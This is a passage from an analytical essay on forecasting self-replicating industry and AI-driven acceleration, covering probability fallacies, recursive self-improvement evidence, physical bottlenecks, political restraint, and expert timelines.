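P(all five) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × P(4, given 1 to 3) × P(5, given 1 to 4)

The numbers in this table are illustrative. They show how the arithmetic works and are not estimates of the real probabilities.

| Assumption | Calculation | Result |
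|---|---|---|
| Each condition has a 70% chance, independently of the others | 0.7⁵ | 17% |
| Meeting the first raises each of the others to 90% | 0.7 × 0.9⁴ | 46% |
| The same, but success makes people warier, so permission drops to 50% | 0.7 × 0.9³ × 0.5 | 26% |

Dependence can change the answer even more than this. Five conditions that each have a 70 per cent chance of holding could have anywhere from a 0 to a 70 per cent chance of all holding, depending on how they are related. The chance would be 70 per cent if they always held or failed together, and it can't be higher because all five can't be more likely to hold than any one of them. It could be zero if the conditions tended to exclude one another.

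In the second row, a condition has a 70 per cent chance overall and a 90 per cent chance when AI can do the cognitive work, so it can have only about a 23 per cent chance when AI can't (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.23 ≈ 0.7). Someone who thinks the other conditions depend strongly on AI should therefore consider them unlikely if AI progress stalls.

### Two opposite errors

People often find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in the following year. They asked a second group to estimate the chance of such a break together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group's typical estimate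 was more than three times as high, even though a break with an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the break easier to imagine. A story in which an AI designs a better robot hand, a car company converts its plants to make robots, and the robots then build a chip factory is easier to believe for the same reason.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, called the opposite error the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone lists many steps required for an outcome, gives each a moderate probability, multiplies them and gets a tiny number. This goes wrong if the person forgets that success at one step makes the next more likely, avoids giving any step a probability near 100 per cent, or overlooks other routes to the same outcome. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive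 to win the Republican presidential nomination. Even odds at each stage gave Trump a chance of about 2 per cent, but he won the nomination the next year.

The number of steps is partly a matter of choice, so the error is easy to make. If someone split each of the five conditions in two and gave all ten parts a probability of 70 per cent, the combined probability would fall from 17 to 3 per cent, even though the scenario was no less likely. Each part would need a probability of about 84 per cent to keep the original result.

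There are also several ways around the listed conditions. Special-purpose machines could do work that humanoids can't, and people could do the last few tasks or steer robots from a distance. If two independent routes each have a 50 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 75 per cent.

Defenders of multiplying reply that the method is sound, because the formula above is a basic law of probability, and that the remedy is to estimate each factor on the assumption that the earlier steps have succeeded. One famous failure is also weak evidence against the method, because events with a 2 per cent chance sometimes happen. Enthusiasts can also misuse the warning by defending any improbable story with the claim that each step follows almost automatically from the last, which brings back the conjunction fallacy. A useful check is to break down the opposite outcome with equal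 care, asking what would have to happen for industry still to depend on human labour in 2100. The probabilities of the two outcomes should add up to 100 per cent, so if both come out at 5 per cent, at least one estimate is wrong.

### Would an intelligence explosion supply the engineering?

Many people who see a strong link between the conditions are thinking of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI and progress keeps accelerating. The resulting systems could presumably solve any remaining engineering problems in robotics and manufacturing.

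Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) set out Forethought's case for this in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. They describe three feedback loops and expect AI to automate them in the order shown.

| Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates, with earlier loops included |
|---|---|---|
| AI software | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make a new stock of chips | About 75% |
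| Chip production | Years to build a chip factory | About 90% |

Progress accelerates if doubling the research effort more than doubles the result. For software, a related Forethought study estimated that doubling the cognitive effort produces 1.2 doublings of the result (a factor of about 2.3), with a range from 0.4 to 3.6 doublings. At 0.4 doublings, the result would improve by only a third, and progress would slow. Davidson and colleagues call their odds very rough. The odds apply only once AI has automated the work in question, and they leave out regulation and conflict.

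The 90 per cent figure can't support the case for self-replicating industry without circular reasoning. The third loop, in which robots mine the materials for chip factories, build the factories and run them, already assumes that AI can control machines and that the machines can make their own parts. Only better software and better chip designs could help bring about those conditions.

By late 2026, there was direct evidence about the software loop, commonly called recursive self-improvement (RSI). Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is crossed when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI improves. In July, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 did not cross it. Its August risk report again put its models below the threshold, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Anthropic then asked METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, to examine the claim,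 and METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data.

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated from benchmark scores that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Its best guess, the article reports, is that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. If that share applies to the extra 0.9, AI's help alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold.

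On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on what Anthropic had observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The negative findings from the summer therefore no longer describe where Anthropic thinks it is heading.

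METR's result surprised some specialists. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. Another limitation is that the twofold figure applies to tasks that are easy to measure.

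A research programme can double its speed and then stay at the new speed. An intelligence explosion needs feedback strong enough to keep increasing the speed, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call self-sustaining acceleration. It occurs if progress keeps speeding up even when the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. In their model, this requires

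return to research × effect of AI ability on research × effect of better algorithms on AI ability > 1.

They set the first factor at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have each roughly tripled every year. They measure AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, and put the third factor at about 6.5. The middle factor must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

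Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure by comparing two Claude models 16 points apart. Coding tools gave little clear benefit when the earlier model came out in February 2025, and by 2026 Anthropic's staff reported working four times as productively, which the researchers think is probably too high. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, since 4^(1/16) is about 1.09. The researchers concluded in September that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining, though it appeared to be getting stronger.

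An average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. The Indian Express reports that staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimate they are 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If those estimates are accurate and the newer model is less than five points ahead, productivity rose by more than 15 per cent per point (1.15⁵ ≈ 2). But the estimates came from informal polls and interviews, and individual productivity usually rises more than total research output, which also depends on computing power. In a 2026 note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and do not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

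The evidence therefore suggests a growing feedback in AI research, but it does not yet show that the feedback can sustain itself. It gives even less support to the claim that AI would supply the missing engineering. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that most of the economy needs. They think near-term acceleration is more likely in work that a computer can check quickly, such as software and mathematics, than in messier work. An AI that was superhuman at training AI might still have much to learn about engineering, because a program can be rerun in seconds, whereas a design fault in a gearbox may appear only after months of wear.

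Self-replicating industry could also develop without an intelligence explosion. Davidson and MacAskill argue in *When will AI transform the physical world?* that the case for feedback is stronger in physical industry than in software. As in Binder's calculation, robots could multiply without the new ideas that better software requires. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from 80,000 Hours, describes one camp that expects AI research to take off within 3 to 12 months and industry to follow, and another that expects chips and robots to drive a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years. If the software feedback loop died out, the gradual acceleration could still happen, provided that AI still became good enough to run the machines.

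### Steps that take physical time

Faster thinking shortens only the parts of a project that consist of thinking. If engineers take six months to design a plant and builders take twelve to construct it and get it running, an AI that designed the plant instantly would cut the total from 18 months to 12. Cunningham and colleagues find the same pattern within AI research. When overall efficiency depends on two processes and AI improves only one, progress speeds up briefly and then stalls because the other process limits it.

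Each of the five conditions includes some work of this kind. Improving an AI requires experiments on real computers and training runs that last months. To make a robot reliable, engineers must learn how its joints, sensors and cables wear. Testing a thousand robots for a month would give plenty of data on early failures but none on failures in the second year. Engineers can speed up wear with heat and heavy loads, but they need to know beforehand which kind of failure to provoke.

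The parts condition will probably take longest to meet, because it includes chip factories and the machines that equip them. Davidson and colleagues estimate that even with existing factories, producing as many AI chips as the world already has would take about a year. 80,000 Hours expects digital scientists to make rapid progress in fields such as mathematics and then be limited by their inability to act in the physical world. That would make robotics extremely profitable and attract investment, but the first large factories would still take time to build.

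AI could shorten many of these delays by rejecting bad designs before anyone builds them, running many tests in parallel and planning construction better. Davidson and colleagues expect the delays to shrink as AI improves, but they consider a takeoff within days very unlikely because models take months to train and the supply of computing power is limited. Physical delays affect the chance that self-replicating industry arrives by a particular date much more than the chance that it ever arrives.

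### Permission and restraint

Meeting a scenario's technical conditions could make people less willing to permit it. Binder mentions that, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the American government temporarily placed export controls on the model because of its hacking abilities. Cunningham and colleagues also point to the Trump administration's reaction to another Anthropic model, Mythos, as a reason to give political barriers more weight, since the administration had previously favoured leaving AI companies alone.

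Local opposition has already stopped some construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite The Economist's report that opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over the previous three years were worth $85 billion. An industry that doubled every year would also need new mines, power lines and factories, and people living nearby might oppose those too.

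Binder argues that such restraint would fail because of competition: someone would agree to have the robots. If one American state banned them, the factories would go to another state, which would collect the profits. If the United States refused and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both refused, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the technology, and the temptation would never go away.

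This argument depends heavily on how long the restraint lasts. If industrial output doubled every year and one country paused for 90 days, a rival that had been level with it would then produce about 19 per cent more (2^(90/365) ≈ 1.19). After a two-year pause the rival would produce four times as much, and after five years 32 times as much. Governments might accept a 90-day pause for the sake of safety, but few would accept a five-year one unless their rivals had also stopped.

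Some restraint in AI development already exists. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he also proposed a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic already waits 14 days, except for safety work. The company estimates its lead over the main Chinese developers at 6 to 12 months, according to Dima's *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (2026). A developer with a lead of that size can delay briefly once and stay ahead, but repeated delays would use up the lead unless others slowed down too. When Amodei called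 for a general slowdown in September, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed, according to the Indian Express.

Binder's argument also holds only if the country that allows the industry can build it. A small country with permissive laws would still have to import chips, machine tools and robots until it could make its own. Davidson and colleagues list the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as important to the supply of advanced chips. These countries could greatly slow a newcomer by refusing to sell to it, until someone else could make the same equipment. They would have much less power over China, which has a strong industrial base. Davidson and colleagues think an explosion that included chip production would be more likely than a software explosion to involve China and the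 Gulf states, because they are willing and able to expand industry quickly.

An agreement to hold back self-replicating industry would need to include China and the countries that supply advanced chipmaking equipment, but at first it might not need to include every country. Inspectors would also find it easier to check than a limit on AI software, since mines, power stations and chip factories are hard to hide. The agreement would become harder to maintain as more countries learned to make the equipment.

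## Why the dates are so uncertain

Forecasts of self-reproducing factories go back at least half a century, and forecasts of human-level AI go back further. The factory forecasts tended to overestimate how fast progress would be, while several recent AI forecasts underestimated it, so no single adjustment will correct the dates in today's forecasts.

### Past forecasts

Between 1973 and 1976, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry supported a study called "Methodology for Unmanned Manufacturing". According to Freitas and Merkle, it described a factory that would make about 2,000 different parts around the clock with a crew of ten, instead of the roughly 750 workers a conventional factory needed. It also named "self-reproduction" as one of the factory's capabilities. The study led to a seven-year national programme with a budget of 12 billion yen (about $57 million), but the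 programme had the narrower subject of flexible manufacturing, in which a production line can switch quickly between products. Nearly 30 years later, Freitas and Merkle listed many plants that ran unattended at night or for certain processes. They also reported that total automation was usually less cost-effective than automating selected steps, and that people still did most of the wire routing and sensor fitting.

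In January 1981, the Japanese company Fanuc opened a plant in which computer-controlled robots made other robots, with nobody present for one or two of the three daily shifts. Fanuc expected about $70 million of output in the first year with 100 staff, and $300 million with 200 staff five years later. The plant failed economically and eventually closed. In 1998 Fanuc tried again with a factory where a two-armed robot assembled smaller robots from supplied parts. Fanuc was right in 1981 about what robots could do but wrong about whether the plant would be profitable, which is a good reason to be cautious about the plants of 2026.

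Some forecasts are too vague to check. In 1995 Raj Reddy, who headed the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, listed "95% self-replicating systems" among the challenges that would come within technological reach in 20 years. As Freitas and Merkle quote it, the phrase could refer to 95 per cent of the mass, parts or work. Reddy's colleague Hans Moravec predicted that by 2040 robots would design and build factories that make improved versions of themselves. That date is still ahead, but such dates can move by decades. In 1988 Moravec expected human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he changed this to 2040.

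In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and those that had already failed. This is good evidence that expertise did not help people predict when human-level AI would arrive, but a new forecast of 20 years could still be right.

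Brooks, the critic of humanoids, has scored his own predictions every New Year since 2018. For many of them he gave only an earliest date. He expected dexterous robot hands to become generally available no earlier than 2030, and an affordable robot that could get around almost any American home no earlier than 2035. Such a prediction fails only if the technology arrives before that date. A good score would therefore show that Brooks was right to doubt the optimists, but not how much longer they would have to wait. He expects long waits because, he says, making something work at scale is "orders of magnitude harder" than satisfying the first few dozen customers.

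Forecasters of AI software have recently made the opposite mistake, underestimating how soon it would advance. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) about future AI. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance, and the experts 8.6 per cent, to the gold-medal result that AI systems achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

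AI nearly reached a newer panel's end-of-year forecast while the panel was still answering its survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. One question was about the longest software tasks that an AI could complete 80 per cent of the time, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours.

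Specialists who follow AI closely also made forecasts that proved too low. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt writes that, for software engineering work a computer can easily check, he had expected AI to manage tasks about four times as long as METR's tests suggested. He now thinks the factor is about 20. The annual State of AI report predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off, but it rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to roughly $3 billion in 2025. The report now counts that prediction as a miss, but adds that its doubts about whether the robots would find useful work may still prove right.

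Some recent errors were in the opposite direction. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027* that described very fast progress. The group later compared the scenario with events up to mid-2026 and found that actual progress had been roughly 70 to 90 per cent as fast. In the scenario, China had also merged its AI projects by then, which the group thinks did not happen.

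Self-replicating industry needs both kinds of progress. A forecaster would choose a later date after correcting for Fanuc's failure, but an earlier one after correcting for the mathematics result.

### Current forecasts

Most current forecasts cover only AI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panellists when a majority of them would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as the human labour. A system could therefore qualify even if it could not operate a forklift and was too expensive to meet Binder's definition.

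The panel's median estimate was an 80 per cent chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it did, the median estimates were a 25 per cent chance by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. This answer is often shortened to "AGI by 2050", which omits the 20 per cent chance that AGI doesn't arrive before 2100. Multiplying by 0.8 to account for that gives about a 20 per cent chance by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. These products are approximate because they combine medians from separate answers, but they suggest that AGI becomes more likely than not between 2050 and 2065.

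The AI Futures Project forecasts an earlier stage, the "automated coder". An AI company has one when it would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this stage from late 2029 to mid-2028, a change of more than a year in three months. The group's forecasts moved slightly earlier again in its second-quarter update.

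One of its methods extrapolates the uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimates that the uplift is now 2, that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings and about 21 months. But nobody has measured the current uplift well. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of a METR study's results, as a rough lower bound, while a survey of Anthropic's staff gave 4. With the other figures unchanged, the automated coder would be about 44 months away if the current uplift is 1.04 and about 13 months away if it is 4.

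Robotics forecasts are more relevant, but they mostly concern single products. Denain and Rivière published their report together with a series of robotics questions on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. On Metaculus, only 19 forecasters contributed to the estimate that commercially available robots would be able to build a personal computer by 13 August 2030. The considerations listed beside the question, such as standardised components, suggest that "build" meant assembly, which is a small part of making a computer. Metaculus forecasters also gave a 74 per cent chance that a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new tasks from video would cost under $20,000 before 2030. They estimated that 3.47 million humanoid robots for household tasks would be sold globally before 2031 (Metaculus, 2024). All three predictions could come true while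 people still ran every mine and chip plant.

A few forecasts do concern an industry that can reproduce without people. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for a population of AI systems, together with its chips, power stations, factories and robots, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. This is very close to self-replicating industry with complete closure, with the important difference that the definition doesn't specify how quickly or at what cost the system must reproduce. A system that took 40 years to double would qualify, though it would produce nothing like an industrial explosion.

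In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra separates AI research from AI production, which covers everything needed to make and run AI systems. Each can reach "parity", the point at which removing the AI would slow progress more than removing all the people. Greenblatt uses a similar milestone that also covers fighting wars, and he says it requires fully autonomous manufacturing. The table compares forecasts for these milestones with the narrower forecasts.

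| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast | Includes automated production? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo) | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 | No |
| Metaculus | Robots build a personal computer | August 2030 | Only a small part |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Panel agrees AGI exists | Median 2047, if before 2100 | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Panel agrees AGI exists | Median 2050, if before 2100 | No |
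| Cotra | Parity in AI production | Median mid-2032 | Yes |
| Redwood Research (Greenblatt) | Parity in AI production and war | Median late 2034 | Yes |
| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI | More likely than not by early 2036 | Yes |

Cotra expects automated production some 15 years before the median expert expects AGI, which is odd because the experts' AGI would not have to do any physical work. The dates evidently depend more on the forecaster than on the event being forecast, so a timeline that takes AGI from one row and factories from another would be unreliable.

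Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, is far more sceptical than Cotra about AI becoming self-sufficient. In their debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Lee gave a median of 50 years, with a chance of less than 10 per cent within 20 years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. His forecast and Cotra's are personal judgements rather than the output of a model, and they are the most direct forecasts available for self-replicating industry.

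### Why forecasters disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what counts as the arrival of powerful AI. According to Planned Obsolescence, a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects it within a few years. On a modern farm, for example, machines do most of the work, but output would fall to zero if all the people vanished. Machines could become able to produce some food without people long before they could produce as much without people as with them. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the work and nobody can tell how replaceable the remaining people are. If so, even a perfect forecaster could not give the year of arrival, because observers would be unable to date it afterwards.

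The dates also depend heavily on how many human workers a scenario still includes. Lee thinks AI could direct a society of workers with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. But he thinks this would take tens of millions of workers, because the jobs that are hard for robots are spread all over the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the last 1 per cent of the work, that person has to be in Chile. Cotra finds it plausible that only thousands of people would be needed, alongside millions of robots.

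Forecasts also differ because forecasters use different historical comparisons. Lee compares humanoids with Starship's wheeled delivery robots. These already worked well six years ago, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots still aren't everywhere, and Lee suspects that repairs, human support and thin profits have slowed their spread. Cotra asks whether a clear trend in capable robots would deserve the same trust as the trends in solar panels and batteries. Lee largely agrees that it would for manufacturing costs, but he doesn't think the trend has started, because today's humanoids are not yet the product whose growth matters.

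The economist Robin Hanson extrapolated from a much longer period. His paper *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998) models an economy in which growth becomes explosive as the share of capital devoted to making more capital approaches the share of the returns that investors keep. He estimated that the ratio of the first share to the second rose from 13 per cent in 1750 to 68 per cent in 1995. At that average pace it would reach 100 per cent around 2140, which fits his own estimate that this would take about a century and a half.

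Hanson doubted that any single technology could bring the date much closer. Such a technology would have to raise the return on the worst project that investors still fund, which means improving nearly every kind of capital at once. Even free electricity generation would do little at first, since most of the price consumers pay is for transporting the electricity. This argument is strong for computers or cheap power but weaker for full automation, because nearly every project uses labour. The choice between Hanson's date and Binder's calculation therefore depends on whether one regards AGI as one more technology or as a new supply of workers.

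Cotra and Lee disagree about whether trends in AI carry over to robots. Cotra thinks that poor control limits humanoids more than poor bodies do, and that training on a very broad range of physical tasks will produce general skill, as broad training did with language. Lee replies that the bodies wear out. A robot whose elbow motor fails every week would be uneconomic however clever it was, whereas a human body repairs many of its own injuries. He also points out that Waymo's self-driving software handled 99 per cent of situations correctly ten years ago, but it was very hard to predict how long reaching 99.99 per cent would take. He thinks that going from a first robot with human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable ones would take another 10 to 20 years.

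Lee and Cotra also disagree about unwritten knowledge. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the plants, because so much depends on what particular people know about particular machines. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on this work by then, because it is profitable, or that AI will be able to learn it by trial and error. Her answer works better for chip plants than for the thousands of less profitable companies that supply them, though she expects general-purpose robots to do those companies' work.

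Forecasters can allow for unknown obstacles by choosing later dates than their models give. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project starts from a model that gives a 70 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 per cent by January 2035. He lowers these to 60 and 80 per cent, partly because a mathematical model leaves out problems that nobody has thought of. His colleague Eli Lifland made a similar correction to an earlier model, moving his median for a slightly stronger milestone from December 2028 to 2030, and now thinks 2030 was the better estimate.

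Kokotajlo makes almost no such correction. The group's three methods, which use coding uplift, company revenue and the length of tasks AI can do, gave him nearly the same date, and he takes this as a reason for more confidence. The agreement deserves some weight, but less than agreement among three separate studies would, because all three methods feed into the same model and the same people chose the inputs. Those people acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

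These dates depend partly on what forecasters assume about political choices. The AI Futures Project states that it assumes progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Greenblatt's dates mostly leave out aggressive government action, and Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the capabilities exist. Suppose a forecast gives a 50 per cent chance of reaching a milestone by 2032 without restraint, and there is a one in three chance of a pause lasting past 2032. The overall chance is then 33 per cent (0.5 × 2/3). Two forecasters who agree about the engineering could therefore publish different dates because only one of them included the pause.

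### Adding three uncertain intervals

Even with a settled definition and set of comparisons, the uncertainties add up. Suppose that self-replicating industry needs three stages: AGI arrives, robots become capable enough to do the physical work, and the first automated factories and robots grow about a thousandfold, which takes ten doublings. Those doublings would take 10 years at Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of one year each, 30 years at three years each, and 60 years at the six-year doubling time of today's robots.

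The other durations in this table are invented for the example. Each of the three values in a row is equally likely, and the stages are independent.

| Stage | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | 5 years | 15 years | 40 years |
| Robots become capable, after AGI | 1 year | 5 years | 20 years |
| Thousandfold build-out | 10 years | 30 years | 60 years |
| Total | 16 years | 50 years | 120 years |

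Counted from 2026, the shortest of the 27 possible combinations ends in 2042 and the longest in 2146. Just over half of the totals lie between 40 and 80 years. The median total is 65 years, but the middle values for the three stages add up to only 50, and only 10 combinations finish within that time. Adding up the most reasonable guess for each stage therefore gives a date that is too early.

This happens because each stage can overrun by much more than it can finish early. For example, AGI can come at most 10 years before its middle value but up to 25 years after it. Greenblatt similarly warns against subtracting one median from another to find the time between two milestones. His median date for AI that outperforms top experts is about 3.5 years after his median date for parity in AI research, but his median for the time between them is about 1.75 years if parity comes before 2035. One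 reason for the difference is that he expects a shorter wait if parity comes early.

If such links made the three stages in the example all short, all middling or all long, the chance of finishing in 16 years would rise from 1 in 27 to 1 in 3, and so would the chance of taking 120 years. The stages could also overlap, as in Cotra's forecast, which depends on companies automating factories while AI is still improving. If robots had completed three of the ten doublings before AGI arrived, the build-out afterwards would be 3 years shorter with one-year doublings and 18 years shorter with six-year doublings.

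The example also shows why a precise growth calculation can't yield a precise date. If someone proved that the doubling time would be exactly one year, the build-out would take 10 years, but the total could still be anything from 16 to 70 years because the start of the build-out would be as uncertain as before. Binder's calculation gives the length of the build-out but not when it would start. The NASA team's timetable for its lunar factory had the same limitation, since it began with a seed that nobody has built.

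### What should change an estimate

An observation helps decide between two views to the extent that it is more likely under one than the other. Suppose someone thinks Cotra's and Lee's views are equally likely. They estimate the chance that, within several years, a manufacturer will report that its humanoids worked for a year in several plants with few repairs, and put it at 80 per cent on Cotra's view and 40 per cent on Lee's. If such a report appears, their probability for Cotra's view should rise from 50 to 67 per cent (0.4 ÷ 0.6). If none appears in that time, it should fall to 25 per cent (0.1 ÷ 0.4). These percentages are invented, but writing down such estimates in advance makes it harder to treat every result as confirmation of one's own view.

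The most informative results about when AGI will arrive would come from work that is hard to check. Greenblatt gave his AI systems two software projects that would take people years, and they completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. On a difficult AI research task, they made only a few days' to just over a week's progress, mainly because they chose poor ideas and divided their time badly. He thinks this kind of judgement is improving much more slowly than the general ability to carry out tasks. A new record on programs with automatic tests should therefore change forecasts of AGI's arrival less than a comparable improvement in judgement would, and forecasts of automated mines even less.

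Cotra would like to see graphs of how good robotic hands are and how many humanoid robots factories make. If general-purpose robotics made no progress in two or three years, she would push back her forecast for the robot route. She would still think an early date possible, because very capable AI might develop microscopic replicators instead. Lee would watch how many robots there are, how much they cost and how easy they are to repair. He says large numbers of cheap, reliable robots would change his mind even if their hands were poor, because people could redesign equipment with bigger knobs.

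Cotra and Lee would interpret growth in specialised robots differently. Cotra would count it as progress if machines were taking over more of the tasks in chip plants, power stations and mines. Lee expects fixed arms and self-driving vehicles to do 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs while people do the rest, so he would take rapid automation without many humanoids as a sign that people were still essential. Both positions are reasonable, because specialised machines can do most of the work without reducing the number of people needed to near zero.

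Cotra therefore proposes mapping the whole supply chain for AI and tracking the number of people without whom it would stop. She guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions. If the figure were 20 million, reaching 1,000 would take about 14 halvings, or 14 years at one halving a year. The last halvings might be much slower than the first, for the reasons Lee gives. Still, a steady fall would be better evidence about self-replicating industry than any forecast of AGI.

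Cheaper robots justify a smaller change to the expected date of self-replicating industry. If the Metaculus forecasters are right, a general-purpose robot that learns from video will cost less than $20,000 before 2030. That would make a large build-out more affordable, but the robot could still break down every week. If Hanson is right, the slowest part of the system is a better guide to the date. The date should barely move if robot output doubled every year while mines, power lines and chipmaking equipment grew by a few per cent. A new chip plant that opened with a tenth of the usual staff would justify a much larger change.

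## How much attention the scenarios deserve beside present AI

Self-replicating industry could be ten years away or a century away, or it might never come, so it isn't obvious that anyone should work on it now. The same people could work on AI that already spreads misinformation, makes biased decisions or displaces workers. The case for giving the distant scenarios some attention has four premises:

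1. The stakes are very large.
2. The probability is not negligible.
3. Work done now can change the outcome.
4. That work does more good than the same effort would do elsewhere.

The case depends on all four premises. For example, the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, which satisfies the first two, but work on that problem doesn't need to start this decade.

### Multiplying stakes by probabilities

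The first three premises are often combined in one multiplication:

expected benefit = value at stake × change in probability that the work brings about

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) examines a well-known example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom about existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential. If a billion people lived on Earth at any time for another billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by one-millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then be worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸, or 100 million lives. Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill similarly estimated that early work on detecting dangerous asteroids cost 14 cents per life saved. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that saving a life with bed nets against malaria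 costs about $5,000.

This reasoning does not apply directly to self-replicating industry, which could make people much richer and is not in itself a catastrophe. But the industry's stakes are large even if one ignores people who will live millions of years from now. A country whose output doubled every year would soon far outproduce a rival whose output stayed the same, which could overturn the military balance. The astronomical numbers of future people matter more for self-replicating spacecraft, since one of Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, 10³⁶ future lives, assumes that people settle the Milky Way.

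### Pascal's mugging

Suppose a stranger asks for $10 and promises to use magic to save 10²⁰ lives. Someone who gives the promise a 10⁻¹⁵ probability of being true would calculate an expected benefit of 100,000 lives and hand over the money. If they lowered the probability to 10⁻³⁰, the stranger could raise the promise to 10⁴⁰ lives. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging. A person who always made decisions this way would spend their life serving whoever made the largest promise.

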